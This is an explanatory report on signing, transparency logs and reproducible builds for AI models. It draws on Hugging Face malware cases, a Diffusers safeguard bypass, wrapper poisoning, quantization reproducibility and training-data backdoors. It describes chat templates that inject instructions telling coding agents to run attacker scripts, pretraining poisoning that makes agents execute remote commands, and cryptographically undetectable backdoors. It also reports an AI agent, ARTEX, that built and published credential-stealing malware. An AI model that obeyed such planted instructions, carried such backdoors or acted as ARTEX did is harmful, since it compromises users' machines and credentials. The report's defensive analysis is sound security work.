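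In a 2023 demonstration called PoisonGPT, the French company Mithril Security edited the weights of GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon but otherwise behaved almost normally. The company uploaded the model under the name EleuterAI, without the "h". A malware scan would not have revealed the edit, because the false answer came from the weights, not from program code. If EleutherAI had signed its models, a user who checked for its signature would have rejected the copy.

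### The copy of Privacy Filter

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text, according to The Hacker News (2026). On 7 May, researchers found a copy under an account called Open-OSS. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the attacker copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word, including the link to the real documentation, and added an instruction to run a script. On Windows, the script installed a program that stole passwords and other credentials. The function that fetched the malware had a name suggesting that it verified a checksum.

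The copy reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer says these numbers were almost certainly inflated, because 657 of the 667 accounts that liked the model had names that fit one of two patterns typical of automatic generation. The number of real victims is unknown.

If OpenAI had signed the original, a check for OpenAI's signature would have rejected the copy. But the attacker could have validly signed the copy as Open-OSS, and a hub that labeled it "signed" without naming the signer would have made it look safer than it was.

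A transparency log would have added little, because OpenAI would have found nothing wrong if it had searched for signatures in its own name. Searching for similar names works for EleuterAI, which is one letter short of EleutherAI, but Open-OSS doesn't closely resemble "openai". OpenAI could also have searched for the model's name, but that would have turned up any harmless copies too.

The script also fetched its instructions from a public website that the attacker could edit. The attacker could therefore change the malware without changing the digest of any file in the repository, and neither a signature nor a log would have revealed the change.

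Digests are still useful for finding related uploads. HiddenLayer discovered six more repositories, which another account had uploaded on 24 April. All six contained an identical script that contacted the same website, so anyone who had identified one could have found the others by the script's digest. The script in the fake Privacy Filter was slightly different, so a search for its digest would have missed all six.

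### Files that could change between check and load

Some models come with their own program code, and Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for running image, video and audio generators, should refuse to run it unless the user has agreed. Zaban and Shani (2026), in *FaceHugger*, describe several ways around this safeguard. The library has about seven million downloads a month. In the affected versions, it loaded a model in four steps:

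1. It requested the model's settings file.
2. It checked whether the settings called for custom code, and stopped if the user had not allowed any.
3. It requested the rest of the repository.
4. It loaded the model and ran any custom code that the downloaded settings called for.

By default, each request fetched the newest version. If the publisher changed the repository between the first and third steps, the library checked one version and ran another. The gap lasted about 0.3 seconds in Zaban and Shani's tests, and the attack worked only if the user had no stored copy of the model. An attacker couldn't reliably target a specific person, but could repeatedly alter and restore a popular repository.

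Suppose a model has 10,000 first-time downloads a day, spread evenly. Each change would catch an average of about 0.035 users (10,000 ÷ 86,400 × 0.3), so the attacker would need about 29 changes, each followed by a reversal, to catch one person.

Another flaw required no timing, because the check and the loader searched for custom code differently, and the loader could find a file the check had missed. Hugging Face released a corrected version around the start of May, nearly three months before Zaban and Shani published the details. The corrected version moved the check to the point where the code loads, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*. Neither account describes a real attack that used the flaws.

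Adding a signature check at the second step would not have fixed the problem. The program has to download all the files, verify the signature over the complete set, and then load those same bytes. This would stop someone who had stolen only an upload token, but a malicious publisher could sign both versions. Pinning one revision works against both attackers, because the two requests then return the same version.

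If the hub logged every change, this attack would be conspicuous, because the attacker in the example would leave about 58 entries for each victim. The hub's own version history is a weaker record. Zaban and Shani found a similar flaw in Transformers, Hugging Face's library for language models, and point out that a publisher could exploit it and then delete the malicious version from the history. A log would preserve the deleted version's digest, but only if the hub logged each change before serving the new version. A list of digests published once a day would miss a version that existed for a few seconds.

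### Five models found in a scan of 3.27 million

On 26 November, a security researcher who publishes as Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models. The five models used GGUF, a format popular for running compressed models on personal computers. A single GGUF file contains the model's weights, settings and chat template, a small program that formats the conversation as text for the model.

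Düzgün (2026) explains in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* that two of the models came from an account called Mir2k. Each file contained a program for taking remote control of a Windows computer, hidden after the weights, where software that runs models never reads. The program could not start by itself. On 26 November, days after the upload, the account changed both chat templates so that the models would begin their answers with a command for the user to run, which would unpack and start the program. The other three models came from a different account, and their templates inserted instructions into the conversation telling coding agents to download and run a script.

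The title's "2400+ Victims" overstates the evidence. The five models had 2,428 downloads, and Düzgün acknowledges that a download is not a person. The Mir2k models account for 1,946 of these, and their users also had to run the command. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model File* (2026) adds that copies downloaded before 26 November contain the hidden program but not the template that activates it.

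Signatures would not have stopped Mir2k, which could have signed the files before and after the change. Someone who pinned the first version would have avoided the new template but still had the hidden program.

A log would have helped more here than with the fake Privacy Filter. It would have shown when each file was replaced, even if the account had rewritten its history or Hugging Face had taken the repository offline. A user could then have used the digest to identify which version she had. The log would not have shown that the change was malicious, because GGUF keeps everything in one file and correcting a typo in the template also changes the digest.

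Digests did help to trace one of the files to another service. *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, reports that by 29 November Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories, but that Ollama, which also distributes models, still offered one of the files and showed 173 downloads. KIberblick recognised the file by its digest without downloading it. The attacker could have prevented this match by changing a single byte of the file, which would have changed its digest.

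### Models published by an AI agent

On 24 November, an AI agent called ARTEX uploaded a program for stealing passwords and keys from servers, presenting it as a fine-tuned version of Llama, Meta's family of open models. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises an investigation by the security company JFrog. ARTEX is designed for attacking computer systems and was running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Fourteen seconds after the upload, it tested the program on its own machine and published its own keys.

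Five hours later, the same account, under a new name, uploaded a second model that had no weights. Hugging Face gave no warning about it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the agent's repositories the same day. JFrog found no sign of a real victim, and nobody has identified the person directing the agent.

The agent could probably have signed its models too, since an agent that can set up a Hugging Face account may also be able to set up a login that Sigstore accepts. Calling the model a fine-tuned version avoided a conflict with Meta's signature, since nobody expects Meta to sign other people's modifications. A company that accepted only signers it already knew would have rejected the model, but it would also have rejected models from honest newcomers.

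A log that recorded the account's permanent number, which did not change, could have connected the two names, but not if the agent had opened a new account each time. A log also could not have flagged the first upload, because there was no earlier release to compare it with and no impersonated publisher to notice the entry.

24 Chasa's *Китайски хакери удариха хранилище на Microsoft чрез AI агенти* reports that an intruder gained access to an administrator's account in Microsoft's GitHub organisation and released malicious versions of agent-framework, a package that is used to build AI agents and has nearly 200,000 downloads a month. After the first malicious version was removed, the intruder uploaded another through Microsoft's official PyPI account. A user who checked only the account name would have accepted both. Microsoft could have spotted the extra releases by monitoring a log of its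 releases.

### Signing the weights but not the files around them

A signature on the weights would not have covered the scripts in the fake Privacy Filter. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, published in August 2026, tests what an attacker can do with such unsigned files. The researchers left the model unchanged but altered the wrapper (a program that prepares the user's question and formats the model's answer) and a settings file that the wrapper reads. The attack is "conjunctive" because neither file triggers it alone.

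The wrapper contains a hidden marker, and the settings file contains two digests, *a* and *h*. The wrapper alters the answer only if both of these conditions hold:

- **HMAC(k, marker) = a**, where HMAC is a hash that depends on a secret key *k*
- **SHA-256(N(W)) = h**, where W is the wrapper's text and N removes comments and differences in spacing

The first condition ensures that only someone with the key can set up the trigger. The second disables the attack if anyone substantially edits the wrapper. Someone inspecting the settings file sees only two random-looking strings.

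The researchers tried this with 15 models, including some available only through a company's servers. The trigger always worked as designed, but the altered text did not always reach the final output.

| Defence | How often the altered output still appeared, by model |
|---|---|
| None | 90–100% |
| Inspecting the settings file | 71–80% |
| Scanning the wrapper | 69–78% |
| Filtering prompts and answers | 66–76% |
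| Signing with Sigstore, but not the wrapper or settings | 73–82% |
| Signing and checking everything | Not measured; blocked by design |

The safest interpretation of the fifth row is that partial signing did not stop the attack, although the figures suggest modest protection. A signature on the weights can't affect what an unsigned wrapper does to the answer, and the researchers attribute variation in these figures to how programs display, read and filter the output.

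Ordinary tests would probably not reveal the alteration either. With the altered wrapper, accuracy at judging the sentiment of film reviews fell from 91.3% to 90.8%. The changes to the output were deliberately harmless, mostly a visible banner or disclaimer. The wrapper could insert these every time, but it reordered recommendations in only 17% of cases and reordered the cited sources in fewer than 1%, largely because most answers contained no suitable list.

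The trigger works only if the secret key is present where the wrapper runs, and the paper does not explain how an attacker would get the key onto an unsuspecting user's computer. A simpler malicious wrapper would need no key, though it would be easier to detect. The conclusion about partial signing holds for both wrappers, because both would lie outside the signature.

Signing the whole bundle prevents the attack because changing the wrapper or settings changes a signed digest. This is a logical argument, not an experimental result, and it depends on who signs. In the researchers' scenario, a malicious developer repackages a good model and uploads it again, and could validly sign the altered bundle under a different name.

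The model-signing format described earlier covers a whole folder. But companies often write their own wrappers after downloading a model, so they have to sign those themselves and check them when the model runs. The researchers propose a small program that compares the wrapper with an approved digest each time the model answers and records which wrapper it used. The program added less than 0.5% to the response time. It would not detect a malicious wrapper that the company had approved.

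### Scanning compared with signing

A malware scanner can flag harmful content in a model from an unknown publisher. A signature check is of little use for such a model because it only detects whether the model was changed or signed by the wrong party.

| Problem | Malware scan | Check for the expected publisher's signature |
|---|---|---|
| Recognisable malware from a new account | Often detects it | Fails only if the user insists on a known signer |
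| Malicious chat template signed by its author | Often misses it | Passes |
| Altered weights under a lookalike name | Misses them | Fails |
| Genuine file replaced on the hub | Detects it only if the new file looks harmful | Fails |
| Malware signed with a stolen identity | May detect it | Passes |

Scanners miss attacks for several reasons. In March 2026, *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (halaali198, 2026) described a supposed language model that contained no real weights, only code to give an attacker control of the user's machine. It had been on the hub for three days and had 108 downloads. Every scanner had either reported no issue or not yet finished. Poisoned templates are difficult to detect because they are valid template code, which standard scans accept, as Promptfoo's *Chat Template Hidden Instructions* notes. The conjunctive-poisoning researchers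 also put a demonstration on Hugging Face without triggering a warning. These examples show that scanners can fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often, since people rarely publish reports about a scanner that worked.

Some flagged models are false alarms. Those in Nguyen and colleagues' study included one that Hugging Face had made for testing software.

Even an accurate scanner would produce mostly false alarms if malicious models are as rare as Düzgün's scan suggests, at five in 3,273,389, or about one in 655,000. A scanner that caught all five but wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless repositories would raise about 3,278 alarms, of which only one in 656 would be correct. The true number of malicious models is surely higher, because the scan looked only for particular tricks. But even with 500 of them, only about one alarm in eight would be correct.

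Signature checks have false alarms of their own, for instance when an honest publisher forgets to sign an updated file.

The two methods could work together for chat templates. Pillar Security's *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation* notes that anyone who reads a template can identify suspicious logic, but people don't yet treat templates as security-relevant code. In January 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 180,000 quantized models, with only about 2,600 distinct chat templates among them. A hub could review these short programs once, sign a list of the approved digests, and send any unlisted template to a reviewer. Mir2k's altered templates would then have needed a review before anyone could download them.

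## Compressed copies: the signed model is often not the one people run

Many people who run models on their own computers use a quantized (compressed) copy made by someone other than the developer, and the developer's signature doesn't cover that copy. Liu and Tsai examined 198 popular repositories of such copies, and none recorded enough for an outsider to repeat the compression and be sure of getting the same file. The problem looks fixable, because they rebuilt several of the files by working out the missing details.

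### Rounding the weights

Quantization replaces each weight with a small whole number, called a code. Neighbouring weights form a block that shares one scale, and the program running the model multiplies scale and code to get an approximate weight:

- **code = weight ÷ scale, rounded to the nearest whole number**
- **restored weight = scale × code**

A 4-bit code has 16 possible values, for example −8 to 7. Here is a block of four weights with a scale of 0.10:

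| Original weight | Code | Restored weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.68 | 7 | 0.70 |
| −0.31 | −3 | −0.30 |
| 0.12 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 0.00 |

The compressed file contains the codes and the scale but not the original weights, which nobody can recover from it. In the GGUF format, a basic block has 32 weights, which take up 512 bits at 16 bits each. Storing them as 4-bit codes with one 16-bit scale takes 144 bits, or 28% as much.

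The loss of quality can be small. Kurt (2026), in *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, compressed an 8-billion-weight Llama model into 13 GGUF formats. Q4_K_M, a common 4-bit format, cut the file from 16 gigabytes to about 5, while the average score on five tests fell from 69.5 to 69.2. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by about 3%. The loss was larger with the most aggressive 3-bit format, which lowered the model's score on school maths problems from 77.6 to 68.3.

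### Who makes the compressed copies

Quantized models accounted for 12.2% of downloads of popular models in 2025, up from 1.1% in 2023, according to Longpre and colleagues. Intermediaries do much of the quantizing. Three community groups that repackage other developers' models, often by quantizing them, accounted for more than 22% of downloads of recent models.

Suppose a volunteer compresses a lab's signed weights and uploads the result. The volunteer could sign the compressed file, but the signature would be equally valid if they had added a backdoor. To check whether the file came from the lab's weights, someone has to compress those weights again and compare the results.

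A lab could avoid the problem by compressing and signing its own models, but it is unlikely to supply every size users want for every model. One publisher in Liu and Tsai's study offers 23 compressed versions of a single small model.

### How Debian checks its packages

Makers of free software have faced a similar problem for decades. Anyone can read the source code, but most people install a compiled program and can't easily tell whether it came from that code. Reproducible Builds' *Definitions* calls a build reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can recreate bit-for-bit identical copies. An outsider can then rebuild the program and compare digests.

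Debian, a free operating system based on Linux, has come close to doing this for everything it distributes. *Reproducing Debian in the real world* (Levsen, 2026) reports that rebuilds matched 97.2% of the packages for standard PC processors in Debian's next release. Debian records the environment in which it built each package, and the rebuilding program recreates that environment. An older set of tests varies the environment to find out what affects the result. In those tests, 96.9% of an earlier release was reproducible.

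A mismatch usually has a harmless cause. The most common are timestamps and build folder names, which programmers can remove or standardise. In an earlier snapshot of the next release, Reproducible Builds found that 2.0% of packages came out different and 1.3% didn't build. But Levsen points out that the unexplained differences could include a backdoor, which is a good reason to eliminate the harmless ones.

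In May 2026, Debian's *bits from the release team* announced that Debian "must ship reproducible packages". Debian's software now holds back new packages that fail the reproducibility test and existing packages that used to pass but now fail, although the release team can grant exceptions.

Somebody also has to do the rebuilding. OpenSSF's *Reproducible Build* reserves the term "verified reproducible build" for a result that an independent party has reproduced. Levsen asked other people to run rebuilding services so that users wouldn't have to trust him alone, and he plans for them to share their results through transparency logs.

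### What 198 popular repositories recorded

Repeating a compression requires more than the original weights. The GGUF files in Liu and Tsai's study mostly come from llama.cpp, a free program for compressing and running models. Its output can depend on the release, how it was compiled, and an optional calibration file. This file contains statistics from running the model on sample text, which help the program place rounding errors where they do less harm.

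In August 2026, the researchers selected the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face. Two had no GGUF weights, which left 198 repositories from 61 publishers. They chose one file from each, usually the Q4_K_M version, and searched its metadata and the repository's model card for the information needed to rebuild the file.

| What was available | Repositories, out of 198 |
|---|---|
| Full-precision weights, and the calibration file if the publisher used one | 148 |
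| The same, with the weights in the repository itself | 111 |
| The llama.cpp release, stated on the model card | 19 |
| The compiler, processor type or floating-point setting used to build llama.cpp | 0 |
| Everything the study required | 0 |

The figure of 148 is an upper bound. Liu and Tsai gave a repository containing a compressed fine-tuned model credit if the parent model's weights were public, even though rebuilding the compressed copy would require the fine-tuned weights.

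The last row is zero partly because the GGUF file format has no field for the build environment. No file could have passed based on its metadata alone, and publishers don't give the build environment on their model cards either. For 44 of the 198 files, the researchers didn't establish that the environment makes any difference.

Debian's 97% counts successful rebuilds, while Liu and Tsai's zero counts complete records, so comparing the two would be misleading. Someone who lacks a complete record can still try likely settings until the result matches. The researchers showed that this works for at least three of the 198 files, and nobody has measured how many others it would work for.

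### Rebuilding eight files

Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild compressed files from four repositories belonging to one publisher, bartowski, which contain Qwen models with 0.8 billion to 7 billion weights. Bartowski discloses more than most publishers, including the full-precision weights, the calibration file and the llama.cpp release. From each repository, the researchers rebuilt the Q4_K_M file and an 8-bit file, Q8_0. They compared the files tensor by tensor (tensors are the large tables of numbers that make up a model) and ignored the metadata, where llama.cpp records details such as the calibration file's location on the publisher's disk.

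Following the model card alone reproduced one of the eight files, the Q8_0 version of the largest model. None of the Q4_K_M files matched.

This is partly because the name "Q4_K_M" doesn't determine the format of every tensor. For the three newer models, bartowski stored some tensors more precisely than llama.cpp's standard recipe would. The model card doesn't mention this, but a rebuilder can read each tensor's format from the compressed file's header. Copying these formats from the file under test gives a dishonest publisher little room to cheat, since the formats control only how precisely the program stores each tensor.

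The other missing detail was a compiler setting called floating-point contraction, which affects how the program rounds its calculations. The Q4_K_M version of the smallest model has 335 tensors, and both details were necessary to reproduce all of them:

| Information used | ARM processor, default setting | ARM processor, contraction off | x86 processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card only | 140 match | 260 match | 260 match |
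| Model card and recipe | 193 match | 335 match | 335 match |

With the right recipe and setting, seven of the eight files matched on x86, the type of processor in most PCs and servers. For the newer models, contraction was already off in the ordinary x86 build, so supplying the recipe was enough.

On ARM, the type of processor in recent Macs, five of the eight matched. Two of the other three differed in a single tensor, because the two kinds of processor write different codes for a block of zeros. These codes restore to the same weights but produce different digests.

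The file that never matched was the Q4_K_M version of the 7-billion-weight model. Bartowski had made it with an older release of llama.cpp, which is optimized for the processor of the computer that compiles it. The researchers tried six configurations, and the best reproduced 170 of 339 tensors. Nobody had recorded what kind of machine Bartowski used, and for many older files that information may be lost.

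The recipe also explained the mismatch in a model from another developer. When the researchers rebuilt bartowski's Q4_K_M copy of a 3-billion-weight IBM Granite model, 263 of its 363 tensors matched with the standard recipe, and all 363 matched with bartowski's recipe.

Rebuilding the calibration file was less successful. Liu and Tsai ran the smallest model on the same sample text with the same release of llama.cpp, but none of the 186 sets of statistics exactly matched the originals. Although the typical difference was only about 0.005%, compressing the model with the new calibration file changed 141 of the 335 tensors. Publishers therefore have to supply the calibration file itself, not just instructions for making it.

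Every file in these trials came from one unusually open publisher, so the results show that it is possible to rebuild recent files exactly, but not how often this would succeed across the hub.

### Why one compiler setting changes the weights

Computers keep a limited number of digits, so a program that multiplies two numbers and adds a third normally rounds after each operation. Many processors can instead do both in one step and round only at the end. Contraction lets the compiler, which turns source code into a program the computer can run, use this combined step.

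Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.23 × 1.27 − 1.56. The exact product is 1.5621. Rounding this to 1.56 before subtracting gives 0, while rounding only at the end gives 0.0021.

Such small differences rarely matter, but llama.cpp relies on calculations like this to choose the scale for each block. In many formats, it tries several scales and keeps the one with the smallest total error. For the block of four weights in the earlier example, a scale of 0.11 gives these results:

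| Original weight | Code | Restored weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.68 | 6 | 0.66 |
| −0.31 | −3 | −0.33 |
| 0.12 | 1 | 0.11 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 0.00 |

The squared errors add up to 0.0025, exactly the same as with a scale of 0.10. When two scales tie or nearly tie, a rounding difference in the last digit can determine which one is chosen. One computer would store a scale of 0.10 and a first code of 7, and another would store 0.11 and 6. The two files would have different digests even though nobody had tampered with the model.

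Liu and Tsai tested this by compressing a 1.5-billion-weight model into four formats on an ARM Mac and an x86 Linux machine. With the default settings, the results differed between the machines for the three formats that search for a scale, but were the same for Q8_0, which doesn't. Turning contraction off made all four formats match.

In Q4_K_M, the setting changed about 0.22% of the weights. Debian's programmers can remove a stray timestamp without affecting the program, but these differences are in the weights themselves, so they can't be removed in the same way. Either everyone has to use the same setting, or the publisher has to record which one it used.

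Turning contraction off raised perplexity from 10.744 to 10.750, or 0.06%. That is about the measurement's standard error, so the difference could easily be chance. The measurement covers only one model in one format, but the increase is far smaller than the 3% that Kurt measured for compression itself.

Other programmers have made the same change. A new version of Apple's compiler began using contraction by default, which altered the output of some audio software. *Resolve #883*, a proposed correction from 3GPP, the body that sets mobile-phone standards, turned contraction off in that software. An equivalent change to llama.cpp was still awaiting approval in September 2026.

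### Why a near match is not enough

A verifier who can't recreate the exact build environment might accept a file that nearly matches the rebuilt one. Liu and Tsai examined how much tampering this would let through. A weight typically differs very little between untampered builds, whereas changing its 4-bit code by one step moves it about 20 times as far. A simple statistical test can therefore detect random tampering once it affects enough weights.

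The threshold depends on how many build environments the verifier has to allow for. The researchers set it using five pairs of environments. At that threshold, an attacker could change just under 0.2% of the weights without detection, or about 2 million weights in the 1.5-billion-weight model.

A carefully aimed attack needs far fewer changes. The researchers slightly changed the numbers that represent a single word in the model's vocabulary, keeping each change below the test's threshold. The altered model completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". The attack worked on two of the three prompts they tried. None of their statistical tests detected it, but an exact comparison would have.

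### A manifest that names the original

Liu and Tsai propose that whoever compresses a model should sign a manifest listing everything that went into the compressed file. Other people could then repeat the compression without guessing what was used.

| Entry in the manifest | Why a rebuilder needs it |
|---|---|
| Digest of the full-precision weights | To start from the same original |
| Format of every tensor | A name such as Q4_K_M leaves some formats open |
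| Digest of the calibration file | Recalculating the file gives slightly different numbers |
| Release of llama.cpp, compiler settings and processor type | Each can change the stored bytes |
| Tokenizer, chat template and other metadata | The compressed file includes them, and they affect the model's answers |

The model-signing format that Sigstore uses doesn't require this information. It would cover a calibration file in the signed folder, but it wouldn't show which compressed file the publisher made with it. A draft standard submitted to the IETF for recording a model's history includes a digest of the compression program, which identifies the program but doesn't explain how to build an equivalent one on a different computer. The ggufpacker tool already packages the necessary inputs for the files it produces, so people would mostly need to agree on what the manifest should record.

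Most users would never rebuild a model themselves. Under the proposal, independent rebuilders would publish signed results in a transparency log, and users could look up the file's digest there. The log would prevent anyone from quietly deleting a report of a mismatch. One honest rebuilder would be enough to expose a bad file, and others could refute a false report of a mismatch by repeating the calculation.

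Rebuilding only a random sample of each file would save less work than it might seem. If an attacker has altered *m* of a file's *N* blocks and a verifier rebuilds *k* of them, the chance of finding at least one altered block is roughly:

**1 − e^(−km/N)**

A 7-billion-weight model has about 27 million blocks of 256 weights, the block size used by formats such as Q4_K_M. To have a 95% chance of detecting 100 altered blocks, a verifier would have to rebuild about 810,000 blocks. If only one block were altered, the verifier would have to rebuild 95% of the file for the same chance. To check even a sample against an ordinary digest of the original, the verifier would also have to download the entire original, about 14 gigabytes.

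Some compression methods run on graphics processors and may never give identical results on different machines. For these, Liu and Tsai suggest having secure hardware sign a statement of which program ran on which inputs. Users would then have to trust the hardware's manufacturer, whereas anyone with a suitable computer can check the output of a reproducible method by running it again.

### Faithful copies of a bad original

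A successful rebuild links the compressed file to the weights the compressor started from, which may not be the developer's own files. Liu and Tsai's trials started from a full-precision GGUF file that bartowski had converted from the developer's release. The researchers repeated this conversion for one model, with 1.5 billion weights, and got an identical file. For any other model, somebody would have to repeat the conversion before relying on the developer's signature.

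Someone dishonest who compresses a model could also choose a calibration file that skews the result. The manifest would identify the file, and a rebuild using it would match, but neither would show that the file was harmless.

The original weights may be harmful too. An attacker can prepare a model that behaves well at full precision and misbehaves only after quantization. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated the first such attack on GGUF. An honest volunteer who compressed the model would unknowingly produce the harmful version, and every rebuilder would get the same file. Testing the full-precision model wouldn't reveal this attack, so safety tests need to cover the compressed versions that people run. A rebuild also wouldn't reveal that someone had corrupted the original during training.

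## Training records: a model can be corrupted before it is signed

If someone corrupts a model during training and the lab then signs it, the signature certifies the corrupted model. An outsider can corrupt a model through data poisoning, planting harmful examples where a lab will collect them for training. Ruling out corruption requires evidence about how the lab made the model, which is much harder to provide than a digest.

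### How little poison is enough

Labs train language models on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) found that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents, not their percentage of the training text. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage, which would be impractical for a large model.

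The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They gave larger models proportionally more text and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens (words or pieces of words). They wanted the models to write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish.

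The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-weight model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. In fine-tuning, the attack also needed about the same number of poisoned examples when the number of clean ones rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

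Gibberish is more of a nuisance than a danger, but the researchers chose it because they could measure it without further training. They did not give these models the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. In a separate test, a backdoor that switched the model from English to German gradually weakened as training continued on clean data.

### From gibberish to commands

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, a follow-up a year later that also involved Anthropic, tested whether poison can survive that later training and do real harm. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained three small models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands. The backdoor made the agent download a script from the attacker's address and run it. Because the attacker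 can rewrite the script at any time, a single memorised command gives them lasting control.

One of the two triggers tested was a rare string of symbols, which an attacker would have to plant where the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on a computer at Anthropic.

| Model size | Agent ran the command: file path | Agent ran the command: rare string |
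|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These figures are the share of test requests for which the agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts, so the rate per attempt is lower. Without the trigger, the agents issued the command in at most 0.06% of samples. They did as well as clean models on ordinary tests.

The most effective poisoned documents were plain prose resembling manuals, forum answers or notes on code changes, and included a passing statement that a certain path calls for a certain command. Poisoned documents that showed example conversations reached only 3.2% with the file path in the largest model. This makes filtering training data harder, because a false sentence in a technical note looks much like a true one.

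The follow-up doesn't show that 250 documents can hijack an agent. Poisoning 0.1% of the training data took roughly 500,000 documents. With 2,500, the 4-billion-weight model issued the command on 1.4% of requests. That result comes from a single training run that used the rare string, and the researchers did not test the file path at that level. Planting half a million documents unnoticed would be hard, but it may be possible. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter enough of Wikipedia to poison about 0.27% of one widely used training set.

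### Backdoors that no test can find

A dishonest trainer can corrupt a model more effectively than an outsider who plants text in its training data. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays another company to train a loan-approval model. The company keeps a secret key and uses it to sell applicants a small change to their application, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount, that guarantees approval.

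Let *h* be an honestly trained model that answers +1 (approve) or −1 (reject). The dishonest trainer produces a model *h̃* and a key. For any application *x*, someone with the key can compute a nearly identical *x′* such that:

**h̃(x′) = −h̃(x)**

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm that lacks the key can tell *h̃* from *h* noticeably better than by guessing. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that such backdoors exist in two settings.

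**If the bank can only test the model**, the attack works on any model. The trainer adds a component that checks the small details of the input for a hidden, valid digital signature and changes the model's answer if one is present. The bank would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the original and altered models differ, so the proof assumes only that the signature scheme is secure. Someone who can examine the network's internals might notice the extra component.

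**If the bank can examine everything**, including the weights, the training data and the random numbers, the proof covers two simple kinds of model that rely heavily on random numbers: random Fourier features and networks with one hidden layer. The trainer uses the agreed data and algorithm, but draws the "random" numbers from a distribution with a hidden pattern. To detect the pattern, the bank would have to solve mathematical problems that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve.

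Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient detector can catch every backdoor in a classifier. This is narrower than their conclusion that detection is impossible. Many backdoors will be cruder than theirs, and their proof for full inspection doesn't extend to language models. The result still sets a high standard for training records, because the company in the second setting could publish a truthful account of all its data and code and still deliver a model with a backdoor.

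*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that an outsider who can only poison data can't hide a backdoor this well. If a certain number of labelled examples can teach a model to recognise the trigger, a defender with the same number can use the same training to recognise it too. Choosing a rule too hard for the defender to learn wouldn't help the attacker, because the model couldn't learn it either. In Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, no backdoor both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction.

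In Kaneko's argument, the defender has full access to the model and a supply of inputs already labelled as triggering the backdoor or not. A defender who doesn't yet suspect a backdoor has no such labels. The result is therefore most useful after an incident, when investigators have examples and want to find the full range of inputs that trigger the backdoor.

### How far detection has come

Practical work has concentrated on finding triggers without examples of them. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced research towards a scanner for models with public weights. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) explains that the scanner prompts a model to reproduce fragments of poisoned text it has memorised, looks for recurring strings, and then measures how each string affects the model's output and internal attention.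 It needs no prior knowledge of the trigger and no retraining. Microsoft told The Hacker News (2026) that the scanner raises few false alarms.

In a harder test, the scanner recovered a working trigger from most of six models with backdoors that made them write insecure code. It is best suited to triggers that are fixed phrases. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter, which has no fixed wording. Only one of 512 outputs sampled from the model was related to the trigger, and even that one would not have activated the backdoor.

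Recognising a backdoor as it activates looks easier. *LLM Forensics* (2026) separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly by looking inside models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights, though the researchers already knew the triggers. An attacker who knew the detection method might train the backdoor to avoid it. For agents, Hu and colleagues prefer to screen or restrict commands, because the agent must issue the harmful command whatever the trigger was.

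A clean scan is therefore some evidence against simple backdoors, but it can't certify a model. The alternative is to keep better records of training, which can range from a signed description to a mathematical proof.

### Signed descriptions

The simplest remedy is for the developer to write and sign a description of how it made the model. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), an industry group's guide, recommends treating every such statement as a claim by a named party. A claim can be about the file ("this model has digest *d*"), its history ("we made it by process P from inputs I") or its properties ("it scored 80% on this test"). Users decide whose claims to accept, and can stop trusting a party that turns out to have lied.

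The coalition describes three levels of maturity. The last column adds what a user still has to take on trust.

| Level | What the developer signs | Still taken on trust |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic artifact integrity | The finished model | Everything that happened before signing |
| 2. Signature chaining and lineage | Also the links to the models and other components it came from | That the list is complete and the suppliers were honest |
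| 3. Structured attestations, provenance and policy integration | Also detailed statements about training and properties, which software can check against a company's rules | That the statements are true |

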